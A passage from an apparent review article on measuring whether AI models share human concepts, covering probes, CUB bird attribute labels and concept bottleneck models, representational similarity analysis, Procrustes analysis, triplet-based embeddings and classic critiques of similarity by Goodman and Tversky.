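| Gemma | Text | 49.8 | 0.67 |
| Swin-V2 | Images | 47.0 | 0.74 |
| DeBERTa v3 | Text | 45.5 | 0.68 |
| FastText | Text | 40.2 | 0.91 |
| SigLIP, untrained | None | 15.4 | 1.43 |

Swin-V2 did better than FastText, even though it had no access to words. Models that process images did well even on properties one would expect a model to learn from text, such as what an object is for. Taste was among the easiest kinds of property for the probes.

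Probes may do well on properties such as tasting good or sweet because the things that have them are all foods, which an image model can recognise by appearance, so their success doesn't show that the model represents taste itself. Oneata and colleagues raised this objection and tested it by calculating how far the concepts with each property belong to a single broad category. Probes performed better on properties whose concepts were more concentrated in one category, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.59 for the trained models. A correlation of 0.59 accounts for about 35% of the variation between properties, so categories explain a good part of the scores but not all of them. The untrained network's score of 15 points also shows that a probe can get some way above chance using information in the photographs themselves, without any training of the network.

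Probes require the researcher to choose a property in advance. The sparse autoencoders that Chlapanis and colleagues compared with rating norms produce thousands of candidate features without that choice. In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, Guo (2026) split the activations of GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.1-8B into 16,000 to 32,000 features per layer and compared them with brain recordings instead of norms. The features with semantic content alone reached 94% of the best prediction of brain responses to language, and five types of content tended to correspond to the expected brain regions. This is evidence about broad types of meaning, and it doesn't establish that any one feature stands for a property such as "has feathers".

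Comparing so many features with single properties would also produce some matches by chance. If a property applies to three concepts and each of 32,000 features is active for a random 10% of concepts, about 32 features would be active for all three by chance (32,000 × 0.1³). A match is weak evidence unless it also holds for concepts that the researcher did not use to find it.

### Crowd labels for photographs of birds

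Models that process images are often tested on labels for individual photographs. For example, a label might record that the pictured bird has a red bill, not that birds of its kind do. The best-known collection for this purpose is CUB, described by Wah, Branson and colleagues in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. It has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with about 60 photographs for most species. Online workers answered 28 questions about each pictured bird, such as its belly colour, which had 15 options. The options for all 28 questions make up 312 yes-or-no attributes.

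Wah and colleagues took the attributes from an online tool for identifying birds. The workers chose from a birdwatcher's vocabulary, so CUB is weak evidence of which properties they would have mentioned unprompted. Five workers marked the position of each body part, but only one worker, who was not a bird expert, gave each attribute label. Some workers called a species' belly red, while others called it rufous, a reddish brown. Wah and colleagues warned that attribute labels involve more error and subjectivity than species names.

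Later researchers ran into these problems. *Recognizing Part Attributes with Insufficient Data* (2019) left out the back and tail attributes because their labels were too unreliable, which reduced the number of body-part attributes from 278 to 204. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023) describes CUB-S, a new set of labels that record how sure people are instead of requiring a definite answer. The patterns of uncertainty varied considerably between attributes.

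### One list of attributes for each species

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, used CUB to train a type of model that has to use the dataset's attributes. One part of the model turns a photograph x into attribute scores, ĉ = g(x), and another part predicts the species from those scores alone, ŷ = f(ĉ). A user can read the scores, correct a wrong one and see whether the predicted species changes. An ordinary probe, by contrast, can find information that the model doesn't use in its decision.

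The models predicted about 97% of the attribute labels correctly, but most of these labels are "no", so even a model that always answered "no" would have fairly high accuracy. The models named the right species 76% to 80% of the time, compared with about 83% for an ordinary classifier.

The 97% refers to labels that Koh and colleagues had changed to reduce noise. They took a majority vote within each species, so if workers marked black wings in more than half of the crow photographs, every crow photograph got that label. They then kept only the attributes that applied to at least ten species, which left 112 of the 312. Like a cutoff in a feature norm, this removes attributes that set a few species apart.

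The vote can label a photograph with a feature that isn't visible in it. Suppose that there are 60 photographs of a gull species, that the legs are visible in 45, and that workers mark them as pink in 40. Because 40 is more than half of 60, all the photographs get the label "pink legs", including one of a gull floating with its legs under water. A model that answers "no" for that photograph because it shows no pink legs is marked wrong, while a model that recognises the species and has learned its usual leg colour can be marked right.

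The vote can also remove visible attributes. If 40 photographs of red-winged blackbirds show black males and 20 show brown females, the vote labels the females black instead of brown. Koh and colleagues acknowledge both kinds of exception but consider their approximation mostly true. They accounted for hidden parts when they simulated a user correcting the model, but not during training.

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, measured how often the exceptions occur. The voted labels matched the workers' labels for individual photographs about 82% of the time, which leaves about 20 disagreements per photograph across the 112 attributes. In roughly 13 of these, the vote removed an attribute that the worker had marked. In the other seven, the vote added one that the worker had not marked, and hidden parts can explain only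 these additions. Unsure workers were not the main cause either, because keeping only the labels that workers were most certain about raised agreement to just 84%.

*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (October 2026) still uses the voted labels, with the same 112 attributes and one list per species. It also tests on a collection of 50 kinds of animal that has one list per kind.

### Attributes predicted from the species

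Each species in CUB has its own combination of voted attributes, so a model that recognises the species could infer every attribute without examining the bill, wings or legs. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model can score well above 82% only by using cues to the species. This claim is slightly too strong, because some disagreements with the vote are workers' mistakes. If a worker calls a red belly rufous and the voted colour is red, a model that identifies the colour correctly will match the vote. An accurate observer could therefore score above 82%, though probably not on the attributes of hidden parts.

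The team also trained classifiers to identify species from the workers' labels for each photograph, without the photograph. The best was right 37.5% of the time, while common bottleneck models exceed 70%, so those models must be using information beyond the labels. Some of it may be legitimate detail, such as an exact shade of red that a yes-or-no label can't express.

To see where the information came from, Saralajew and colleagues built a model that bases each attribute score on one small patch of the photograph. When they trained it on voted labels, the patch was close to the right part of the bird for 80% of head attributes but only 18% of body attributes. The model often used the head to predict the colour of the body, presumably because heads are good clues to the species. When they trained it on the labels for individual photographs, the patch was close to the right part for 59% of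 head attributes and 46% of body attributes.

They also blurred the part of the photograph that an attribute names. In a concept embedding model, a popular variant that passes extra information alongside the scores, this lowered the attribute score by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. Blurring a random area had half that effect. Yet blurring the named part changed the predicted species in 19% of cases, so the model was responding to the blur even though its attribute scores barely changed.

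*SUB* (2025) reports a similar failure with computer-generated pictures of birds in which one attribute has been replaced by another. This is the image version of a within-category test, because models can no longer infer the attribute from the species. Models that scored up to 96.7% on CUB recognised the new attribute at most 45.7% of the time, while people recognised it 94% of the time. Models may also find the pictures harder because they are artificial, although people had little trouble with them.

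### The effect of random label errors

In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) treated the voted labels as correct and randomly flipped a fraction of them before training.

| Labels flipped | Attribute accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% |

With 40% of the labels flipped, the model still predicted most attributes correctly but could hardly identify any birds. Accuracy fell to 40% on about a quarter of the attributes and stayed near 99% on the rest, possibly because the model learned to predict "no" nearly everywhere, which is right for most attributes but useless for telling species apart. Correcting all the model's attribute scores by hand raised species accuracy to only 53%, because the part that predicts species had also learned from bad labels.

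With a fifth of the labels flipped, a training method that makes models less sensitive to small changes in their weights raised species accuracy from 50% to 54%. Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, changed the training objective instead. Their objective assumes only that the recorded labels are better than the model's own guesses, not that they are correct. It did better than the standard objective on three datasets, with and without added errors. They also point out that ordinary training creates label errors, because developers often crop photographs at random to add variety, and a crop can cut off the tail while the label for its colour stays.

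These experiments can't show how much harm the species vote does, because random flips make labels harder to predict from the species, while the vote makes them perfectly predictable. That predictability may already have raised Park and colleagues' figure of 96.5% for "clean" labels.

### What a high attribute score measures

A model that scores 97% on CUB's voted attributes has reproduced most of a table of 200 species and 112 attributes. This is a real achievement because the model has to recognise birds in photographs it has not seen. But the score doesn't show that the model's "red belly" responds to red bellies, which is the minimum needed to say that it shares the human concept.

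The table also doesn't represent any one person's view of the birds. If a model labels a belly red and the table lists it as rufous, the model's label might match the word most people who are not birdwatchers would use. Because each label came from one worker, researchers can't calculate a human ceiling or measure how much people disagree about the same photograph.

Labels would be better if several people examined each photograph and could mark parts as not visible. Researchers could then keep the individual answers and score models only on visible parts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) instead generates artificial data whose attributes are known in advance. This removes labelling errors and makes a model's failures easier to explain, but the researchers' own rules determine the right answers, so researchers could learn nothing from a perfect score about how people see birds.

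## Comparing the pattern of similarities

A probe tests one property at a time, whereas comparing similarity structures usually gives a single score for how well two whole patterns match. That score can be high even when the model gets only the broad categories right.

### Correlating two tables of similarities

The most common method is representational similarity analysis (RSA). A researcher chooses a set of concepts and works out how similar each pair is for people, for example from ratings or by comparing the concepts' rows in a feature norm. The researcher then does the same for the model, often using its embeddings. A set of n concepts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the score is the correlation between the human and model similarity values across those pairs.

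E, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, use RSA to compare models with brain recordings. They define how dissimilar two pictures i and j are for the model as

d(i, j) = 1 − r(hᵢ, hⱼ)

where hᵢ is the list of internal numbers that picture i produces and r is the ordinary correlation. They calculate d from the brain's responses in the same way, then take the rank correlation between the two sets of values. The model and the brain can have completely different numbers of units, because only the pairwise values enter the comparison.

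The following invented example has three animals and three tools. The model gets the animals and the tools exactly the wrong way round.

| Pair | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| robin, duck | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| duck, salmon | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| robin, salmon | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| saw, axe | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| axe, hammer | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| saw, hammer | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| each of the nine animal-tool pairs | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The average is 0.34 in both columns. Subtracting 0.34 from every value, multiplying the two results for each pair and adding up the products gives 1.136. The squared differences from the average add up to 1.456 in each column, so the correlation is 1.136/1.456, or 0.78. The rank correlation is even higher, at 0.85. Both are high even though the correlation within each category is −1 and, in the model, the robin is closer to the salmon than to the duck.

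The high score comes from the gap between 0.1 for animals paired with tools and an average of 0.7 for the other pairs. More categories make the problem worse. With ten categories of three things each, 405 of the 435 pairs cross categories, and the ordinary correlation rises to 0.85 even if the model reverses the order within all ten. A high correlation over a varied set of concepts may therefore show only that the model separates animals from tools. Researchers can check this by also calculating the correlation within each category.

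RSA can also be a stricter test than comparing judgements directly. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) compared people's judgements of sentences with those of several models. The judgements matched fairly well, but the patterns of similarity between sentences matched much less well. People's patterns correlated with one another at 0.75 to 0.85, so noise in the human data can't explain the models' low scores.

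### Laying one set of points over another

Procrustes analysis compares positions instead of pairs. Each concept is a point in a human space and a point in a model space, and the researcher looks for the best way to lay one set over the other:

1. Shift both sets of points so that their centres coincide.
2. Rotate the model's points, mirror them if that helps, and stretch or shrink the whole set, until the squared distances between matching points add up to as little as possible.
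3. Compare the distances that remain with the spread of the human points.

The usual score is

R² = 1 − (squared distances that remain) / (squared distances of the human points from their centre)

It is 1 if the two sets have exactly the same shape. With the best possible stretching, it equals the square of the Procrustes correlation.

A wide gap between categories inflates this score too. Suppose three animals lie four units to the left of the centre and three tools lie four units to the right, with the members of each category at heights 1, 0 and −1. The squared distances from the centre add up to 100, and 96 of that comes from the gap. A model with the same gap will have an R² of at least 0.92, however it orders the items within each category.

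Rotation also has more free parameters in a space with more dimensions, so some of the fit will be due to chance. For two unrelated sets of 128 points spread evenly through thirty dimensions, R² would be roughly 0.15 instead of 0.

### Fitting positions to people's choices

Rating every pair is impractical for a large set of objects, since 1,854 objects make about 1.7 million pairs. Researchers therefore often use triplet judgements, as in the test of NOVA, and fit an embedding to a sample of the choices. In the odd-one-out version, people see three objects and pick the one least like the other two, which are then treated as the most similar pair.

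To fit the embedding, a program gives each object a list of random numbers, x. It then calculates how likely people would be to pair objects i and j when the third object is k:

P(i with j) = e^(xᵢ·xⱼ) / (e^(xᵢ·xⱼ) + e^(xᵢ·xₖ) + e^(xⱼ·xₖ))

The program adjusts the numbers step by step to make the choices people made more probable. Researchers usually forbid negative numbers and push most numbers towards zero, so that a few properties describe each object. They drop dimensions that hardly any object uses and test the embedding on choices they had set aside. Finally, they give each dimension a name, such as "food", based on the objects that score highest on it.

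*Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), which describes an early stage of the largest collection of such choices, explains why the third object matters. People might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, because both are food, but perhaps not if it is wine. The formula reproduces this effect. Suppose there are two dimensions, food and drink, and the tomato is (1, 0), milk and wine are (1, 1) and the table is (0, 0). The chance that someone pairs the tomato with milk is then 58% when the third object is the table and 21% when it is wine, even though the values for the tomato and milk stay the same.

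That collection uses photographs of the 1,854 objects in the THINGS database. It now has about 4.7 million usable choices from 12,340 online workers, which is 0.44% of all possible triplets. People often disagree, so always predicting the most popular choice would be right only about 67% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. A 66-dimensional embedding fitted to the human choices predicts new ones with 64% accuracy.

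### An early claim that models have no stable core

*Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) uses these methods to argue that people's concepts have a consistent structure across tasks and that language models' concepts do not. The team took 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians from the Leuven norms and estimated the human similarities in three ways. Belgian students had listed features in Dutch, and raters had checked them. Eighteen American online workers chose which of two words was closer in meaning to a third, and ten others rated the similarity of all 435 pairs from 1 to 7. The team made a three-dimensional embedding from each task.

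The feature lists and the triplet choices shared 96% of their variance, measured by the squared Procrustes correlation. The feature lists and the ratings shared 84%, and the triplet choices and the ratings shared 72%. Suresh and colleagues concluded that human concepts are robust to differences in language, culture and task. Task seems to have mattered more than language, since the lowest figure is for two American samples who both worked in English, while the highest is for a comparison of Dutch with English.

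The team then gave the same tasks to GPT-3. The table shows how much variance each of its embeddings shared with each human one.

| GPT-3's task | Human feature lists | Human triplet choices | Human ratings of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature lists, verified by GPT-3 | 89% | 78% | 89% |
| Triplet choices | 82% | 80% | 69% |
| Ratings of pairs | 32% | 14% | 51% |

GPT-3's ratings of pairs also shared less than half their variance with its own results on the other two tasks. As a possible explanation, Suresh and colleagues argue that a common core of knowledge underlies many tasks in people. A model like GPT-3 may have no such core, because its internal numbers for each word depend on the surrounding words.

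That conclusion is broader than the evidence supports. GPT-3's feature lists and triplet choices shared 72% of their variance, the same as the lowest human figure, so the incoherence comes mainly from a different task. In that task, GPT-3 had to answer with a single whole number, while the human values were averages over ten people. Conde and colleagues' comparison of the two ways of reading an answer suggests that the whole numbers may have hidden some of what GPT-3 represented.

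The choice of concepts is a bigger problem. Of the 435 pairs, 225 combine a reptile with a tool. Suppose that similarity averages 0.1 for these pairs and 0.7 for the others, with the same spread inside categories as in the example of the animals and tools. Two systems that agreed only on the split between reptiles and tools would then share about 77% of their variance by ordinary correlation. Much of the human agreement, and much of GPT-3's agreement with people, could therefore come from distinguishing reptiles from tools. Because the Leuven raters judged animals and artifacts on separate lists of properties, the human feature table may also separate the two groups partly by design.

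The theoretical argument also has a gap. A word's internal numbers change with the context, but the weights that produce them stay the same across tasks, so a stable core could be in the weights. Suresh and colleagues note that a larger set of concepts might give a different result, and that other ways of prompting might make the models more consistent. When they had models reason step by step, the match with people improved, but only some models became more consistent across tasks. A commentary, *Conceptual coherence for concrete categories in humans and LLMs*, adds that all thirty concepts were concrete. It argues that bodily experience gives people a core for such concepts, which leaves open how consistent people would be on abstract ones.

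Later work disagrees on how much models' conceptual structure varies with the task. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) still cites the 2023 result as evidence that it does vary. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that a model's concepts settle into a shared structure as the prompt includes more examples. Chlapanis and colleagues found a gap between listing and rating in models from early 2026, which shows that the task still matters a great deal, though they tested abstract nouns and had no matching comparison of the two tasks in people. A fair repeat of the 2023 study would use many categories, report the agreement within each one, and average the model's ratings.

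### What 4.7 million choices reveal about two older models

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave the THINGS triplets to GPT-3.5, which accepts only text, and to Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also accepts images. They fitted 66 dimensions to each model's 4.7 million choices and compared those dimensions with the 66 human ones.

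| | GPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in predicting the system's own new choices | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Best possible accuracy | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Dimensions that match a human one | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | – |

The first two rows are easy to misread. Gemini's embedding reaches 86% of the best possible accuracy at predicting Gemini's own choices, not people's. So 66 numbers per object summarise the model's behaviour well, but that could be true even if its concepts were very unlike human ones.

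The third row does compare models with people. Du and colleagues counted a match when a model's dimension correlated with a human one at more than 0.4. A correlation of 0.4 across 1,854 objects is far above chance, but it means the two dimensions share only 16% of their variance. Some of the matches are partial. For example, people have separate dimensions for animals and disgusting things, while Gemini has a single dimension for insects that overlaps with both.

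Neither model had dimensions for colours such as red and black, which people use. GPT-3.5 received written definitions of the objects instead of photographs, so it could not use the colours in them. Gemini did receive the photographs, so the missing input is not the whole explanation. Both models are now old, and the result may not hold for newer ones.

Du and colleagues also compared two ways of measuring the same model, using 48 objects. They asked each model to make the odd-one-out choices, and they separately calculated similarities from its internal numbers. For the image-and-text model Qwen2-VL, the similarities based on its choices correlated with human ones at 0.70, and those based on its internal numbers at 0.42. For Llama 3.1, which reads only text, the figures were 0.51 and 0.49. The internal numbers for Qwen2-VL came from the part that processes images, before any processing by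 the language part, which may explain why its two results differ so much. Whether Qwen2-VL seems fairly close to people or rather far from them therefore depends on which measure a report gives.

### The same choice for different reasons

Two systems can choose the same odd one out because of different properties. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, studied how often this happens with VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. The classifier can't answer questions, so for each of 20 million triplets of pictures, they found the two with the most similar internal numbers and counted the third as its odd one out. They then fitted 70 dimensions to these choices. The same method gave 68 dimensions for people.

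The overall correlation between the human and model similarities was 0.55. The best-matched dimensions correlated at up to 0.80, but even these could have high values for different things. On a dimension that seemed to stand for animals, people's values were consistently high for animals, while the model's were very low for some animals and high for cages and mesh, perhaps because these often appear in photographs of animals.

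Two raters classed each dimension as visual (such as "round" or "green"), semantic (such as "food-related") or mixed, without knowing which dimensions came from people. Semantic dimensions dominated in people, while the classifier relied much more on visual and mixed ones. The team then removed one dimension at a time and recalculated the probability of each choice to find which dimension mattered most to that choice. In a sizeable share of triplets, people and the classifier made the same choice based on different dimensions, so matching choices alone do not show that the classifier relied on the same dimensions as people.

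E and colleagues also tried to teach models the reasons for people's choices. They used the same procedure to find the most influential human dimension for each triplet, had a language model write an explanation based on it, and trained three sizes of Qwen3-VL on the explanations and the choices. The trained models chose as people did on 56% to 57% of about 450,000 new triplets. This was better than before training but well short of the 64% that the human embedding reaches, and the largest model did no better than the smallest. The explanations are also based on a program's estimate of which dimension mattered, not on records of what people thought.

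E and colleagues report that training brought the models closer to human brain activity. But before mapping the changes, they replaced every decrease, which they regard as noise, with a value near zero. The map can therefore show where the match with brain recordings improved but not where it got worse.

### Training image models on human similarities

Many image models handle broad categories poorly, despite what the animal-and-tool example might suggest. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) collected new odd-one-out choices at three levels of abstraction and tested several image models before and after training on human-like similarities.

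| Kind of triplet | Models before | Models after | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three very different things | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Three things from one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Triplets that test a category's boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The weakest model on the very different things scored 36%, barely better than guessing. It was a classifier, and training a model to label a thousand kinds of object does little to teach it that a dog and a fish have something in common. Before training, it represented lizards as close to some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background.

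THINGS contained too few human choices to train large models on directly, so the team adjusted one strong image model until its similarities predicted those choices with 62% accuracy. They then used this "teacher" model to generate as many artificial judgements as they needed for a much larger set of photographs, and trained the other models on those judgements. After training, the models represented images of animals as more similar to each other and less similar to images of plants.

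The trained models could score higher than the level of agreement among people on the very different things because the team scored each model against the majority's choice, and individual people often disagree with the majority.

The new similarities were also useful outside psychology. With only one labelled example of each class to learn from, the models improved their accuracy in 32 of 40 tests. On a set of photographs that image models tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. This is good evidence that human similarity judgements contain information about the world that ordinary training misses, though a model can benefit from that information without its concepts becoming human in other respects. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which handles both language and images, did about as well as the better image models before their extra training and clearly worse than the trained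 ones, so learning from language had not removed the gap.

### What makes language models fit

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, examined which features of a model's design are associated with human-like similarities. They asked each of 77 open models, with between 100 million and 42 billion parameters, 35,000 triplet questions about 128 objects from THINGS. They built an embedding from each model's answers and used Procrustes analysis to compare it with the human one. A common guide to how many answers such an embedding needs is n · d · log₂ n, where n is the number of objects and d the number of dimensions, which gives about 26,900 for 128 objects and 30 dimensions.

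Models trained to follow instructions matched people better than models without that training, and instruction training was the strongest predictor when all the model features were considered together. Larger models also matched better (a correlation of 0.45 with the number of parameters), but size added little after adjusting for instruction training and layer width. Training on images gave no advantage and was associated with a slightly worse match after the same adjustments, although the sample included few such models.

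Instruction training may help partly because it teaches models to do the task. A model that only continues text may represent a lion as more similar to a tiger than to a banjo and still give a muddled reply to the question. FastText's result supports this suspicion, since this small and much older model did notably well and didn't have to answer any questions. GPT-5.4 fell behind some open models that are much weaker on standard reasoning tests, so a model can evidently become much more capable without its similarities becoming more human.

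Chlapanis and colleagues found that two small models listed properties in a less human way after chat training, which seems to contradict the benefit that Studdiford and colleagues report. The findings could both be right, because the tasks differ. A triplet question names three objects and asks the model to choose between two of them, so most of the difficulty is in following the instruction. A listing question requires the model to come up with the properties itself, and chat training may change which ones it tends to mention.

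The results on images and size also look inconsistent with other studies. Gemini had more human-like dimensions than GPT-3.5, but it saw the same photographs as the human participants, while GPT-3.5 read definitions. Studdiford and colleagues gave every model only words, so a model with visual training had no picture to apply it to. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) found in *Human alignment of neural network representations* that size and architecture made essentially no difference among image models, while the training data and objective mattered much more. They also found that image models represented some concepts well, including food and animals. Language models, however, matched people better within categories such as furniture and containers than within animals and food. Both papers used the THINGS choices, so the difference probably comes from the models or from how the teams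 scored them.

### Categories and typical members

Language models' embeddings generally sort things into the right categories, but they reflect less well which members are typical. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested more than 40 models on 1,049 items in 34 categories. They used data from classic American studies of the 1970s, in which people rated, for instance, how good an example of a bird a robin is.

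To compare categories, the team used a program to divide each model's embeddings into as many clusters as there were human categories. They scored the overlap between the two groupings on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match. The average was about 0.45 for the models' input embeddings and 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, a small model from 2018, reached 0.60. Word2vec, which is even older, did about as well as recent models, as FastText did on the triplets.

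To test typicality, they measured how close each item's embedding was to that of its category name, such as *robin* to *bird*, and correlated this closeness with people's typicality ratings. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.15 for most models of the kind used in chatbots. The layers that best separated categories generally matched the typicality ratings less well than the input layer did.

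The contrast fits the calculation for animals and tools, since a model can do well across categories while doing poorly within them. It is also nearly the opposite of what Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues found in some image models, which were better at comparing things of one kind than at comparing very different things. The difference probably comes from training. Texts about robins and salmon share many words that texts about hammers lack, whereas a photo classifier's training does not reward it for representing that robins and salmon are both animals.

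Shani and colleagues go further and argue that models compress meaning more efficiently than people do, at the cost of nuance. Their measure combines how finely a set of groups divides the items with how far the items lie from the centre of their group, and a lower total counts as more efficient. The models' groups always had lower totals than the human categories. But the clustering program looks for groups whose members lie close to the centre, so categories that people formed for other purposes were unlikely to do better. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether people and models pursue different goals.

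The weak typicality scores may also depend on the method. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) used whole sentences instead of distances between embeddings. It tested whether a model assigns a higher probability to "X is a type of Y" when many Italian speakers had given X as an example than when few had. Models were considerably more accurate when the two examples differed a lot in how many people had named them, with an improvement of almost 20% for the best model, Llama 3.1 70B. The models' probabilities therefore partly reflected which examples come to mind most readily, though only weakly for close cases.

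Shani and colleagues needed access to embeddings, so they could not test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude. They also did not ask any model which bird is more typical. Qwen2-VL's answers about 48 objects differed greatly from its internal representations of the same objects. A low correlation between *robin* and *bird* in an embedding is therefore weak evidence about whether the model would call a robin or a penguin the better example of a bird.

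## What a match or a mismatch can prove

A correlation between a model's similarities and people's may not show that the model and the people have similar concepts. Philosophers and psychologists questioned this kind of inference long before language models existed, because it is unclear what makes two things similar.

### Similar in what respect?

In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that similarity can't be measured by counting the properties two things share. His proof treats a property as a class of things, so "red" is the class of red things. Suppose the world contains only a robin, a penguin and a hammer. The robin and the penguin share two classes, one containing just the two of them and one containing all three things. The robin and the hammer also share two classes, as do the penguin and the hammer. In a world of n things, any two share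 2ⁿ⁻² properties, so counting shared properties would make every pair equally similar.

Goodman argued that counting only the important properties doesn't solve this problem, because importance depends on who is comparing the things and why. At an airport, a bystander notices the shape and colour of the luggage, the pilot cares about its weight, and passengers care about whose it is and where it is going. Saying in what respect two things are similar removes the ambiguity, but it also makes the word "similar" unnecessary, since calling two suitcases similar in weight just means that they weigh about the same.

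A feature norm measures similarity only in the respects that people thought worth writing down, which is the kind of selection Goodman asks for. A model's embedding reflects a different selection, which depends on its training. The norm and the embedding can therefore differ in which properties count toward similarity, even if they match on which things have those properties.

### How the weights change

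Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, put the selection and weighting of features into a formula called the contrast model. If A and B are the sets of features that belong to a and b, then

S(a, b) = θ · f(A ∩ B) − α · f(A − B) − β · f(B − A)

Here f measures how prominent a set of features is. The formula adds the features that a and b share, then subtracts those that only a has and those that only b has. The weights θ, α and β can change with the task.

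The model can explain why people judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea. Suppose that their shared features are worth 4, North Korea's own features 1 and China's own features 5. Shared features have a weight of θ = 1, the own features of the country named first α = 0.6, and those of the country named second β = 0.2. The similarity of North Korea to China is then 4 − 0.6 − 1 = 2.4, and that of China to North Korea is 4 − 3 − 0.2 = 0.8. Cosines are the same in both directions, so a comparison based on them misses this asymmetry in human judgement.

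The wording of the question also matters. Tversky asked 30 people which of two pairs of countries was more similar, and another 30 which was more different. Most people in both groups chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal, with 67% calling the Germanies more similar and 70% calling them more different. Tversky argued that people give more weight to shared features when judging similarity and to distinctive features when judging difference. His participants knew more features of both kinds for the Germanies. If a study asks people which two things are most alike but asks a model which is the odd one out, the difference in wording alone could cause some of the mismatch.

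In Tversky's best-known example, 49% of one group chose Sweden as the country most like Austria, 36% chose Hungary and 15% chose Poland. When another group had Norway instead of Poland, Sweden fell to 14% and Hungary rose to 60%. Tversky argued that people give a feature more weight when it helps them sort the options into groups. With Poland and Hungary on the list, people could sort by political system, which put Austria with Sweden. With Norway and Sweden, it was more natural to sort by geography, which put Austria with Hungary.

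Most of this shift may have happened simply because Norway took votes from Sweden. Together, Sweden and Norway got 40%, compared with 49% for Sweden alone in the other group. With 35 people per group, that nine-point gap could easily be chance. The example was also unusually strong, since the average shift across all twenty sets of countries was only nine points. But vote-splitting can't explain another of Tversky's results, in which people rated how similar neighbouring countries were. The ratings were higher on average when the list mixed European and American pairs than when all the pairs came from one continent. Ratings of how similar a robin and a duck are may likewise depend on whether the study also includes objects such as hammers.

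The contrast model takes features as given. *On the similarity of features* disputes this, arguing that people identify features by judging similarity in the first place. Teams that compile norms make such judgments when they decide that "made of cloth" and "made of fabric" are one property.

*Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) argues that the comparison helps to determine the features. Someone comparing England with the United States may think of football for one and basketball for the other, then realise that both countries play both sports, so the difference becomes a shared feature. Context has a similar effect. People judged a snake and a raccoon to be much more alike when they thought of them as pets. If this is right, a word's features are not fully settled until people know what they are comparing it with.

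Medin, Goldstone and Gentner nevertheless defend the idea of overall similarity, arguing that the respects vary systematically, so psychologists can study them. Overall similarity also helps people predict properties they haven't observed, a use Goodman overlooks. If an unfamiliar snake resembles a rattlesnake in many ways, it may well be dangerous too, but a shared colour alone would be poor evidence of danger. Similarly, a broad match between a model and people gives some reason to expect agreement on untested properties. That reason is weaker if quite different features could have produced the same match.

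### Identical similarities from different features

A five-year-old told that a cloud is like a sponge typically explains that both are round and fluffy, while an adult explains that both hold water and release it later. They agree on the similarity for different reasons. Two systems can likewise agree on the similarities across a whole table for different reasons. The two systems below share no features, although everything in both columns is true.

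| Concept | Features in system A | Features in system B |
|---|---|---|
| duck | flies, swims | has a heart, quacks |
| bat | flies, gives milk | has a heart, sleeps upside down |
| whale | swims, gives milk | has a heart, has a blowhole |
| hammer | has a handle | is made of metal |

In each system, every animal has two features and shares exactly one of them with each of the other two animals. The cosine between any two animals is therefore 1/(√2 × √2), or 0.5, and the cosine between the hammer and any animal is 0. All six similarities are the same in both systems, so RSA and Procrustes analysis would both give a perfect score of 1. Yet only system B has a feature that all three animals share. Goodman made the same point with three discs. One is half red and half blue, one is half blue and half yellow, and one is half yellow and half red. Any two discs share a colour, but no colour is on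 all three.

There are endless examples, because rotating a set of points never changes its similarities. Write the table as a matrix X with one row per concept. The product XXᵀ then contains the dot product of every pair of rows, including each row with itself, and these are all one needs to calculate the cosines. A rotation multiplies X by a matrix Q for which QQᵀ is the identity matrix, so

(XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ

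For example, suppose a duck scores 2 for flying and 2 for swimming, and a penguin scores 0 and 2. Their dot product is 4. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives two new columns, (flying − swimming)/√2 and (flying + swimming)/√2. The duck becomes (0, 2.83) and the penguin (−1.41, 1.41). Their dot product is still 4, but neither column now stands for flying or swimming.

Programs that fit embeddings to people's choices rule out many rotations by forbidding negative numbers and favouring zeros. These conditions don't guarantee a single answer, since systems A and B both meet them. Researchers who name a dimension "food" therefore need evidence for the name beyond the fact that the embedding reproduces the similarities.

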